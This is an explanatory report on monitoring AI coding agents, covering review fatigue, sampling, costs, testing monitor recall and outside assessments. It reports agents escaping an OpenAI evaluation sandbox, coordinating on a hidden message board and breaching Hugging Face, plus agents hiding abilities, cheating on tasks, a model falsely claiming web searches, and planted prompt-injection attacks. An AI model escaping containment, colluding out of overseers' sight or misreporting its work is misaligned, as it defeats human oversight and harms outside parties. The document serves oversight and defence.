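*Automation complacency* is the tendency to check a machine less carefully because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh demonstrated it in 1993 with a simulated flight task. Volunteers steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. The volunteers were busy with other tasks, as a programmer supervising an agent usually is. A reviewer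 with nothing else to do should be less prone to complacency.

Security analysts also face huge volumes of alerts. The supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied logged 115 million network alerts between 2018 and 2022, or about 79,000 a day, which is more than any team could read. It confirmed 11 successful attacks in the same period, about one for every ten million alerts. Alahmadi and colleagues' interview study suggests that analysts may cope by ignoring alarms they have learned to associate with legitimate work. This saves time, but an attack that resembles routine maintenance then gets less attention. The interview study is qualitative, so the "99%" in its title is not a measured false positive rate.

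Users of Claude Code turn off approval requests when they get too many. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks disabled, and 62% of users have at some point disabled the checks or turned off requests about system commands. Too many requests can therefore leave an approval system with no human review.

### Testing the remedies

Sending reviewers fewer harmless cases should help with fatigue and the shift in judgement. Claude Code's users reject whole plans far more often than single requests, but this is only weak evidence for the idea, because people often reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as wanting a different design. Raising the alarm threshold would let more misconduct go undetected, so combining related alarms is a better first step. If an agent triggers 12 flags while trying to reach one forbidden server, a reviewer should receive a single case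 with the user's instruction and the agent's permissions attached. Practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' study wanted this kind of context in their alarms.

*Planted cases.* Airports insert images of fictional weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert. At the example firm, adding 8 planted cases a day to the 408 flags would raise the harmful share only from 2% to about 4%. Raising it to half would take 392 planted cases a day, nearly doubling the work. Short practice sessions are more practical. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing targets because they are rare, and most failed. A brief burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback worked, and people kept up their better judgement for a while when targets became rare again. A firm could start each shift with ten minutes of old cases, half of them harmful. It should keep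 planted cases out of its training labels and never use a real colleague's name in them.

*Second readers.* If two testers had judged each command independently, and either could stop it, they would have caught about 25% instead of 13.6%. Five would have caught about 52%. Real gains would be smaller, because people tend to miss the same difficult cases. Adding more people who each glance at a request is therefore a poor use of reviewers' time.

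A second reader with a different job can be much more useful. When the government wants to deny or revoke a contractor's clearance, it explains why in a "statement of reasons". Lawyers at a separate body, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, reviewed 1,024 of these over a year and rejected 90 (9%) as factually or legally inaccurate, according to ISOO's minutes. All 90 had already passed through investigation and adjudication. The lawyers were checking whether the evidence supported an accusation, so their review protects innocent people but does not catch misconduct that an earlier reviewer missed. A firm worried about missed misconduct should also give a second reader some of the cases that the first reader closed, without revealing the first verdict.

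Rotating reviewers every 50 requests might prevent the decline that Anthropic found. But even if every replacement performed like a fresh tester, the group would still miss about 83% of dangerous commands. Rotation also slows long investigations, because each newcomer has to relearn the case. It suits queues of short, unrelated cases, though regular breaks would probably provide much of the same benefit.

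*Evidence before the conclusion.* A reviewer who sees the machine's conclusion first may look for reasons to agree with it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of images classified correctly fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

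Asking for a judgement first seems to reduce this effect. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared ordinary AI explanations with designs that made people think before relying on the AI, for example by having them decide before they saw its advice. Those designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them less. For the deleted customer records, the reviewer would first see Dana Ortiz's instruction, the permissions at each handover and the command itself, and write down a provisional finding before seeing the classifier's verdict and reasons. This takes longer, so the firm might reserve it for cases that could lead to an accusation or a large loss. When the reviewer and the classifier disagree, the reviewer should record what settled the matter, because that explanation is more useful for correcting the earlier tiers than another case of agreement.

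## How much to check, and at what cost

Careful human review costs far more per case than any automated check, so a firm has to decide how much activity to examine and how closely. The table gives rough daily costs of monitoring the example firm's agents, based on invented prices and the error rates of Claude Code's check.

| Cost | What the firm pays for | Dollars a day |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Two engineers who connect systems and maintain the links between accounts, machines and agents | 1,600 |
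| Storage | 10 gigabytes of agent records, kept for a year | 2 |
| Computation | A quick check on 100,000 actions and a slower one on 8,500 | 185 |
| Delay | 12 hours of waiting for the slower check, with a person idle for a quarter of it | 180 |
| Reviewers' time | 408 flags at $10 each | 4,080 |
| Wrongly interrupted work | 400 mistaken blocks, about 170 of which need a user's answer, at $5 each | 850 |

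The total cost is about $6,900 a day. Reviewers account for almost 60% of it, and storage and computation together for less than 3%. If better checks halved the false alarms, the firm would save about $2,400 a day, which would more than cover a tenfold increase in computation costs. The firm can also afford to store records of activity that nobody plans to examine.

The cost of collection depends mainly on how many systems the firm connects, and much less on how busy they are. A small, unusual system can cost as much to connect as a large one, so it is tempting to leave the small one out.

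The figure of 170 blocks comes from a ratio in a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 ran without approval inside a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what an agent can reach. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

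Manual approval would have interrupted somebody for all 720 actions. At the same rates, the example firm's agents would stop for a person 7,200 times a day with manual approval and 30 times with automated review. At a minute per stop, that would be 120 hours of work against half an hour. The snapshot is illustrative, and the ratios depend on how a firm sets up its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues add that frustrated users switch to a mode without restrictions, so interruptions can reduce coverage as well as waste time.

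### What coverage consists of

A single coverage figure combines four decisions: which systems to connect to the monitor, which sessions on them to examine, how deeply to examine those sessions, and how soon. A weakness in any of them limits the whole system:

share of harm caught in time = s × e × r × t

Here s is the share of harmful activity that happens on connected systems, e is the share of that activity that the monitor examines, r is the recall of the review, and t is the share of detections that come early enough to limit the damage. With values of 95%, 80%, 80% and 50%, the firm catches about 30% of harmful activity in time.

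s is hard to know because firms usually count all traffic rather than harmful traffic. If a firm connects 95% of its traffic but half of the harm happens in the remaining 5%, s is 50%. The count also leaves out any system that nobody has listed. Firms can find such systems by comparing the tokens on the model provider's bill with the tokens in monitored sessions. A large gap means that some agents are running unmonitored.

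The depth of checking varies just as much. A monitor may examine the names of an agent's tools, its full commands, or the whole session with the agent's reasoning, and a firm could describe all three as 100% coverage. Many firms examine less inside a sandbox, as OpenAI did with 93% of the actions in its snapshot. This saves a lot of money and is reasonable as long as the sandbox contains the agent.

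### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

In July 2026, containment failed in one of OpenAI's sandboxes during cybersecurity evaluations. The company was testing what its models could do, so it had left out many of the safeguards it uses for customers. It already monitored agents' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company's technical report explains that monitoring had historically focused on coding rather than research, which OpenAI has since changed. As a result, capable models practising how to break into software were monitored less than agents doing routine programming.

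There were earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board to contact other agents. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June about agents using such a board, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later, heavy agent activity took down an internal service. The security team repaired it and the evaluations resumed, but the people leading that response did not know about the message board.

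The agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, when its security software flagged unusual activity by accounts on an internal service. The next day, OpenAI connected this activity to the break-in, which Hugging Face had already made public.

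Wider coverage would probably have helped, since OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have given more than a day's warning. But people had received the warnings in May and June and let the work continue, so a monitor on the July evaluations would also have required a better response to its warnings.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For its more advanced Astra-class models, the rule covers all work with tools. The company is also spending significantly more on computation for monitoring, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the evaluation continued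 because nobody decided to stop it.

Outside researchers who began examining OpenAI's monitoring later in July estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from its strongest models was eligible for monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *Outside evaluators found ways OpenAI’s agents could slip past its monitor*).

### Why to sample unflagged activity

Even a small random sample might have revealed the problem in July. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, and that about 1,200 of them used the message board. If there were 100,000 agents, the top of that range, 1.2% of them used the board. A random sample of 250 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of those agents.

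The sample would have had to come at the right time, though. Only about 50 agents had joined within the first few hours, so with 100,000 agents running, a 95% chance of finding one of them would have required about 6,000 transcripts. By the time 250 transcripts were enough for the same chance, the attack might already have been under way.

Systems that the monitor covers also need random samples. If the first tier of a cascade never flags a certain kind of harm, reviewers never see an example of it, and the firm cannot learn that the harm exists. In its October description of its monitoring system, OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic as one way it evaluates and improves the system.

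Suppose the example firm samples 5% of unflagged actions. Monitoring misses 17% of the firm's 10 harmful actions a day, so 1.7 a day pass unflagged, or 51 in 30 days. The chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.95⁵¹, or about 7%, so the firm has about a 93% chance of finding at least one within the month.

A sample without any harmful actions is weaker evidence than it may seem. The calculation that shows how many harmless cases a team needs to set a threshold also gives the highest harmful share, p, that n harmless samples leave plausible at 95% confidence:

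(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The firm samples about 5,000 actions a day, so after one clean day p could still be as high as 0.06%. That would mean about 60 missed harmful actions a day, six times the total number of harmful actions the firm thinks its agents take. Thirty clean days would lower the limit to about two a day.

Each harmful action in the sample represents about 20 that the first tier missed, so three in a month suggest that it missed about 60. If reviewers also confirmed 249 harmful actions among those the first tier flagged, its estimated recall is 249 / 309, or 81%. Because the sample contained only three harmful actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 missed actions to 175, and recall could be from 59% to 95%. The firm would need several months of samples for a useful estimate.

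These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every harmful action in the sample. If they recognise 80%, the chance of finding one within a month falls from 93% to 88%, and the limit after a clean day rises from 60 to 75. Clustering has a larger effect on the chance of finding one, which is only 40% if the firm samples whole sessions and all 51 missed actions happened in ten of them.

### Who reads the sample

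At $10 an action, people could read 50 sampled actions a day for $500. Over 30 days, they would have less than a 3% chance of seeing any of the 51 missed actions. A reviewer model that costs 10 cents an action could read all 5,000 for the same price. It should be a different model from the one that let the actions through.

Hall and Thompson tested several AI models as reviewers on agent transcripts that people had already labelled. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80% of cases in which an agent hid its abilities. Catching more cases meant raising more false alarms. Hall and Thompson concluded that these models were unsuitable where a firm must catch nearly everything, but extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is.

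Such an estimate has to allow for the reviewer's errors. If the reviewer has a recall of r and a false positive rate of f, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

For example, if a reviewer with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 12.5% of transcripts, the true share is 0.075 / 0.75, or 10%.

This works when misconduct is fairly common, as it was in the labelled transcripts. At the example firm, the same reviewer would raise about 250 false alarms in each day's sample, and the count would typically vary by about 15 from day to day. A missed harmful action appears in the sample only once every 12 days, so that variation would hide it. The firm would need a much stricter reviewer and a second check on whatever it flags.

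### Uniform, risk-weighted and unpredictable samples

Tax authorities face a similar choice about whom to audit. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) chooses most of the returns it audits because something about them suggests an error, but its National Research Program also audits returns at random. The agency uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to improve the formula that selects other returns. Without them, it could update the formula only with data from the kinds of return the formula already selects.

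A *uniform sample* gives every action the same chance of selection. It is simple and can find harm nobody expected, but most of the effort goes on work where little can go wrong. A *risk-weighted sample* includes a larger share of the actions that are more likely to be harmful or could do more damage. Suppose 5,000 of the example firm's daily actions affect live systems and account for 1.2 of the 1.7 missed harmful actions.

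| | Uniform sample | Risk-weighted sample |
|---|---|---|
| Actions on live systems | 250 of 5,000 | 2,000 of 5,000 |
| Other actions | 4,750 of 95,000 | 3,000 of 95,000 |
| Missed harmful actions found in 30 days | 2.6 | 14.9 |
| The same, if all the harm is in other actions | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The weighted sample finds nearly six times as many harmful actions when the firm is right about the risk. It loses fairly little when the firm is wrong, because it still includes some actions of every kind. The firm can still estimate the total number of harmful actions if it records each action's chance of selection. Each harmful action found on a live system then counts as 2.5, and each one found elsewhere counts as about 32.

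The July incident shows that useful risk weights can come from ordinary data. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI worked this out afterwards, but it could have identified the unsolved tasks beforehand and read more of the sessions on them.

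Financial auditors often weight their samples by value. In *monetary-unit sampling*, they select individual dollars from the accounts and examine the invoice each belongs to, so a $50,000 invoice is 50 times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. The rule of three gives the sample size. To be 95% confident that errors in $10 million of accounts total less than $200,000, an auditor who expects to find none needs 3 × 10,000,000 / 200,000 = 150 selections. A firm could also sample agents' actions this way, weighting each by the loss it could cause, to get an upper bound on its possible losses instead of on the number of harmful actions.

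Risk weighting does not have to make estimates worse. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used IRS data to compare ways of choosing audits. Their method produced unbiased estimates of unpaid tax and recovered about as much money as methods designed mainly to recover it.

Either kind of sample can be predictable or unpredictable. Checking every twentieth session gives 5% coverage, but staff may learn the pattern. ISA 240, the international auditing standard on fraud, requires auditors to make their choice of procedures partly unpredictable. The most direct evidence that unpredictable checks work better comes from shop inspections rather than financial audits. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2021) studied a Chilean ban on selling a threatened fish and found that random visits to sellers reduced illegal sales much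 more than visits on a predictable schedule.

The example firm should therefore draw its sample at random after each session ends, on a system that neither staff nor agents control. It can still announce the overall rate, which may deter misconduct. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, followed more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority audited a random half of them and the next year sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people. Both the audits and the letters increased self-reported income.

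Neither had any effect on income that employers and banks reported directly to the authority, because people already evaded very little tax on it. This suggests that a firm should look for independent records before it pays for more audits of staff. It is much less clear that the prospect of an audit deters an agent. For agents, sampling mainly helps the firm correct the model, its instructions or its permissions after finding a problem.

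### Dividing a fixed budget

A firm with a limited budget can examine many sessions lightly or a few in depth. If the budget B is too small to cover all N sessions, and a review costs c per session and has a recall of r, random selection catches this share of harmful sessions:

share caught = (B / cN) × r

In this invented example, the firm should therefore start with the review that gives the most recall per dollar, r / c, and use it on all 1,000 of its daily sessions.

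| Review | Cost per session | Recall | Harmful sessions caught for $100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | $0.10 | 50% | 50% |
| Full | $0.50 | 80% | 16% |
| Investigation | $10 | 95% | 1% |

Once the light review covers everything, extra money should go to deeper review. With $300 a day, the firm could give half of its sessions a full review and the rest a light one. If it chose the half at random, it would catch 65% of harmful sessions. If it chose sessions on live systems instead, and these included 90% of the harmful ones, it would catch 77%. A full review of every session would catch 80% but cost $500 a day.

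This reasoning does not hold if the light review cannot detect a certain kind of harm. A check that reads one command at a time may have almost no chance of detecting harm that builds up over a session, however many sessions it covers. For each important kind of harm, the firm should work out recall separately and pay for at least one review that can detect it.

Connecting another system is a larger decision because much of the cost comes at once. A system that costs $800 a day to connect and monitor is worth connecting if doing so prevents a $50,000 loss about every two months. Firms may underestimate such losses if they count only the direct damage. After the July incident, OpenAI paused part of its model training to improve security, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The company called the cost and research delays significant.

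A few deep investigations are still useful in ordinary times, even though they are too expensive to run in the numbers needed to measure the miss rate. METR's analysis of the break-in cost an average of about $300 per transcript. At that price, the example firm could investigate ten randomly chosen sessions a month for $3,000. Even if all ten were harmless, more than a quarter of all sessions could still be harmful, but the investigators would probably notice problems that affect every session, such as missing log fields or unlabelled agents.

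They can also find out whether the records are complete enough for a real emergency. Wijk and colleagues visited OpenAI three times, for six days in total, and used the last visit to fill gaps in the transcripts they had received. Their data still lacked a small part of the activity related to the attack.

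## Testing whether monitoring catches what it should

A monitor may raise few alarms because people and agents are behaving well, or because it misses most of what they do wrong. The number of harmful actions it flags is the number that occur multiplied by its recall, and a firm sees only the number flagged. The example firm's first tier flags 8 harmful actions a day, which could be 80% of 10 or 10% of 80.

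A high count of refusals is just as ambiguous. Anthropic reports that the classifier refuses at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer that uses auto mode. It presents this as evidence that the check is useful without slowing legitimate tasks. But with a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken refusal. The count alone therefore does not rule out that most of the refusals were mistakes.

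To measure recall, a firm needs harmful cases that it can identify without relying on the monitor's verdict.

### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the team feeds the saved record of an incident to the current monitor and notes whether it raises an alarm, how urgent the alarm is and how far into the record it comes. The monitor should receive the record in its original order, without anything that investigators added later.

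OpenAI published replay results for its monitoring system in October 2026. According to a summary by the Japanese news site Gigazine, the system flagged 79.6% of recorded incidents as urgent and 91.4% for some kind of misalignment review. About 12% went into a slower queue, where a person might have reached them too late, and nearly 9% were not flagged for misalignment review.

OpenAI also compared three models as reviewers. They caught 20.4%, 63.4% and 79.6% of the incidents, but the instructions were tuned for the third model, so it is hard to say how much better it is than the second. The first two are easier to compare because neither had tuned instructions. The gap between them suggests that a firm that switches to a weaker reviewer could lose most of its recall. There would then be fewer alarms, and managers might mistake that for better behaviour.

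It would take at least 93 incidents to produce all four percentages. If there were exactly 93, the system flagged 74 as urgent and missed 8 entirely, and the 95% confidence interval for the urgent share is about 70% to 87%.

The main weakness of a replay is that a firm can replay only incidents that somebody or something noticed, and that interval does not account for this. Suppose 100 incidents happened and the firm noticed 60. If the monitor would catch 80% of those 60 but only 30% of the other 40, the replay gives a recall of 80% when the true figure is 60%. A replay can also understate the value of a new kind of monitor. If an older monitor found most of the recorded incidents, the set contains few of the cases that only the new one would catch.

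OpenAI also replayed the July incident. In the replay, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached an outside company, which would have left plenty of time to stop them. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the company's production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe.

Both findings are about what a working monitor would have done with the record. A replay cannot show whether a monitor is switched on where the next incident happens (OpenAI's was not in July) or whether staff would stop the work after an alarm (they did not in June). OpenAI also had three months to improve its monitoring after learning what the agents had done, so the July incident no longer tests how the system handles a surprise.

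A drill can test what a replay leaves out. On each connected system, the team runs a harmless session that should trigger an alarm, without warning the responders, and measures how long they take to pause the session. If no alarm arrives, the monitor may be disconnected from that system.

### Planted cases and held-out sets

Planting cases lets a firm test for kinds of harm it has never recorded. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, did this for Anthropic's auto mode in a pilot it describes in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026). It inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions, ran existing benchmarks with fixed cases, and carried out live tests in which the harmful actions did not come from the agent's normal behaviour.

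The inserted attacks covered broad failures, data theft and threats to safety. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, along with recommendations. Anthropic changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on a *held-out set*, a group of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Across both sets combined, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

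The held-out set matters because a developer who has seen an attack can write a rule that stops only that attack. Such a rule would reduce misses on the shared set but not on new attacks. On the held-out set, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. If the old classifier missed 12 of every 100 held-out attacks, the new one would miss 6 of those 12 and about 2 of the other 88, or about 8 in total. So the improvement on unseen attacks was probably close to the improvement overall.

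Reusing a held-out set gradually makes it a less reliable test. If a developer keeps only the changes that raise the score, the classifier comes to fit the set even though nobody at the company has read it. Apollo plans to repeat its campaigns when developers release new versions of their monitors or when models become riskier. It has a commercial interest in doing so, but a monitor can change at any time, and an old result may not apply to the new version.

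Anthropic did not report whether the changes caused more false alarms. A classifier can always miss less by blocking more, so a retest should also include harmless sessions.

Test designers also have to decide what counts as a catch. Apollo asks whether a monitor should step in when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent runs or publishes it. Suppose an agent makes such a change at step 10 and publishes it at step 30. A monitor that blocks step 30 prevents the harm, but a test that expects an alarm at step 10 counts this as a miss. The reason for an alarm matters too. OpenAI tells customers that a flag means only that an agent's actions need review. If a monitor flags the right session for the wrong reason, a busy reviewer might find that reason groundless and close the case.

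The choice of cases affects the result a great deal, as the published miss rates for auto mode's classifier show.

| Test cases | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in approval requests | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, before the changes | 12% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the changes | 7% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |

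The tests covered different versions of the classifier, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the highest miss rate came from the real cases. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, and says Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. That could make them easier to recognise than an honest mistake, although Apollo also designed them to find the classifier's weaknesses.

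A test can also produce an excellent score without testing the monitor much. Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to plant hostile instructions in material that agents read. With auto mode on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models, but only 0.09% succeeded on average with the permission checks off. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks left to prevent. The 720 attempts were ten repetitions of each of 72 scenarios. If repetitions of a scenario tend to have the same result, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the success rate nearer 4% (3 / 72) than 0.4% (3 / 720).

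The same tests are more informative about the automated review in OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with the review on, so the review stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI has since released a new version of the review.

### Staff reports and the misses nobody saw

Staff reports can supply cases that the monitor played no part in finding. OpenAI said in March that its monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported. If there were 30 such incidents, the rule of three would put the monitor's miss rate below 10%, but only for the kind of incident that employees notice. The comparison is valid only if employees made their reports without having seen the monitor's alerts.

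Employees sometimes notice important things early. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, count the message-board sighting in late May among OpenAI's missed chances to spot the activity behind the July incident. A firm should therefore record what staff notice, even when it seems minor, and later check whether the monitor flagged it.

The overlap between two sources of cases can also give an estimate of how many incidents both of them missed. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and lets them go. If a fifth of the next catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish. For incidents, the formula is

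estimated total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of confirmed incidents each detector found, and m is the number both found. Suppose that over a year the example firm's reviewer model finds 80 incidents, staff report 50, and 40 are on both lists.

| | Reviewer model caught | Reviewer model missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reported | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Staff did not report | 40 | Unknown | |
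| Total | 80 | | |

The reviewer model caught 80 incidents, including 40 of the 50 that staff reported. If it caught the same share of all incidents, 80%, there were about 100 in total. Staff and the model together found 90, so they missed about 10.

The estimate works only if the detectors are independent, meaning the reviewer model is just as likely to catch an incident that staff missed as one they noticed. Suppose there were also 50 incidents of a kind that neither could detect. The counts in the table would stay the same and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 150, with 60 missed instead of 10.

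Weaker correlation has a smaller effect in the same direction. If the true total is N, the two detectors have recalls of r₁ and r₂, and both catch a share r₁₂ of all incidents, then on average

estimated total ≈ N × (r₁ × r₂) / r₁₂

If the detectors are independent, r₁₂ equals r₁ × r₂ and the estimate is about right. If the same incidents are easy for both to detect, r₁₂ is larger than that product and the estimate is too low.

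Anthropic's experiment with paid testers provides a check on the method, because Anthropic knew the true number of dangerous commands, which was 1,053. Testers refused 143 commands, the classifier blocked 937, and 137 were on both lists, so the formula gives a total of about 978. That total implies that 35 commands got past both checks, but 110 actually did. The correlation between the checks made the estimated total only 7% too low, but it made the estimate of commands missed by both more than two-thirds too low.

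A firm should therefore usually treat the estimate as a minimum. The formula would give zero missed incidents for OpenAI's March comparison, which is not believable because employees and the monitor probably both catch the obvious incidents.

Detectors that use different evidence, such as a firewall and a reviewer model that reads commands, give better estimates, but they must look for the same kinds of harm. If one mainly finds data theft and the other mainly finds deletions, each might find 40 incidents, with only two in common. The formula would then give a total of 800, which is probably far too high. With a third detector, the team can make an estimate from each pair. If the three estimates differ widely, at least one pair is not independent.

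### Reading live traffic

Replays and planted cases cover failures that somebody has recorded or imagined. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog argues that some failures appear only when models are exposed to the full range of real use, so a developer has to look for them there. The method it describes relies on users' reactions, which tend to reveal when a model has failed to help, sometimes even when the users don't realise that anything went wrong. A reasoning model reads the conversation for such reactions and tries to diagnose what the first model did.

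This can uncover failures that no monitor was built to look for. OpenAI found one in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while telling users that it had searched the web. Once a team finds such a failure, it can build a specific monitor to count how often the failure happens.

Users' reactions are much less useful for monitoring an agent that works alone for hours, because there may be none until the work is finished. They also reveal little about harm to other people, since an employee may be satisfied with an agent that deleted a colleague's files. For these cases, a firm still needs to review random samples of complete sessions. Unlike planted tests, these samples can also give a rough estimate of how often monitoring misses problems in real work.

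### Whether known incidents predict new ones

A monitor that does well on old incidents may have learned general signs of misconduct, or it may only recognise repeats of them. Apollo's held-out result is some evidence for the first explanation. However, the same team wrote both sets of attacks, so the unseen ones may have resembled the shared ones. Insider-threat detectors did much worse when the source of the data changed, for example when detectors trained on the CERT data were tested on records from a different simulation.

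OpenAI's reviewer comparison raises the same question. If the company tuned its instructions on the incidents it later replayed, 79.6% is probably too optimistic for new incidents. The second model's 63.4% might then be a fairer guide to what a capable reviewer achieves without that tuning, though the difference between the models may also affect the result.

A firm can test for this by how it divides its incidents:

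- It can tune the monitor on incidents before a certain date and test it on later ones. This resembles real use, because the monitor has to deal with newer agents and tasks.
- It can leave out one kind of incident, such as misuse of credentials, while tuning the monitor and then test on that kind alone. If recall falls from 80% to 40%, the monitor depends heavily on having seen similar cases.

All the records of one incident have to go in the same set, either tuning or test. If a team put half of the transcripts from July's message-board users in each set, it would be testing the monitor on an incident already used for tuning, and the score would be a poor guide to how well the monitor would catch the next incident.

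Replay tests cannot cover an incident unlike any on record. They are most reliable for comparing two versions of a monitor on the same cases and for checking that an update has not broken anything. A replay score is more likely to overestimate than underestimate a monitor's recall on new kinds of misconduct.

### What outside assessors need to see

The firm that builds a monitor usually chooses the test cases, decides what counts as a catch and publishes the result. Outside assessors can question those choices if they have enough access. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes an unusually open outside assessment. From 21 July to 11 August, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity the company monitored and whether agents could in principle interfere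 with the monitoring. They had access to the company's code, the monitor's instructions and settings, and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

They found several new weaknesses and described their work in a 61-page internal report for OpenAI. Their coverage estimate of 75% to 94% and the 99.9% that OpenAI reported in March describe different traffic at different times, so they don't contradict each other. The gap shows why an assessor needs to know what a firm left out of its total.

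Each kind of access answers a different question.

| What assessors see | What they can check |
|---|---|
| Code and settings | Whether the monitor runs on each system, and what it receives |
| Counts of all agent activity, including the provider's bills | Coverage, including systems that nobody listed |
| A random sample of unflagged sessions, chosen by the assessors | Misses on real work |
| Every test case, including any the firm excluded | Whether the choice of cases flattered the result |
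| Alerts and the response to each | Whether people acted, and how quickly |
| The system again after repairs | Whether the repairs worked |

People without such access can use published incident reports as a partial substitute. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months. Outsiders can use these to ask whether another company's monitor would catch the same behaviour. But OpenAI selects what it publishes, and six reports are far too few to reproduce a replay that seems to have used at least 93 incidents.

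The July and August assessment covered the system as it stood on or before 21 July, when OpenAI was already expanding it. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) adds that OpenAI has told METR it repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR has not evaluated the repairs. A short return visit could establish whether the repairs work, provided the assessors test them with new cases as well as those used in the summer.

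## Effects on staff and legal limits

Most monitored employees have done nothing wrong. How monitoring affects them depends partly on its purpose. *Security monitoring* looks for theft, sabotage and misuse of access, while *productivity monitoring* measures how much people work and how well. Both can use the same records. For example, a login time may show that someone used a stolen password or that an employee started late. But a security team may never contact an employee it doesn't flag, whereas a productivity score can affect everyone's pay or shifts each week. Most research on monitored workers concerns productivity, so it provides only indirect evidence about the effects of security monitoring.

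### Stress, performance and rule-breaking

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 233 results from 70 groups of workers. The last column of the table converts their correlations into the chance that a randomly chosen monitored worker scores higher than a randomly chosen unmonitored one, where 50% means no difference. The conversion assumes equal-sized groups and scores that follow a bell curve.

| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | Chance that the monitored worker scores higher |
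|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | 44% |
| Stress | 0.11 | 56% |
| Performance | −0.01 | 49% |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful conduct | 0.09 | 55% |

These effects are small, and monitoring accounts for only about 1% of the variation in stress. But judging by the average, an employer has no reason to expect monitoring to improve work.

Monitoring can improve performance in some workplaces even if its average effect is near zero. *The Invisible Eye* (Bhave, 2014) linked more frequent monitoring to better performance in two field studies, which included call centres. Call-centre work is easy to measure, and supervisors can use what they learn to coach staff. Supervisors who monitor often may also be more attentive managers, so the link does not prove that monitoring caused the better performance.

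How a firm monitors seems to affect attitudes more than stress. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found more positive attitudes where organisations monitored openly and less invasively. Monitoring without an explicit purpose brought no gain in performance. The version published in 2023, which covered 94 samples and 23,461 people, found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and found higher stress among monitored workers whatever form the monitoring took. A security team that explains its monitoring well can therefore expect less resentment, but workers may still be stressed by it.

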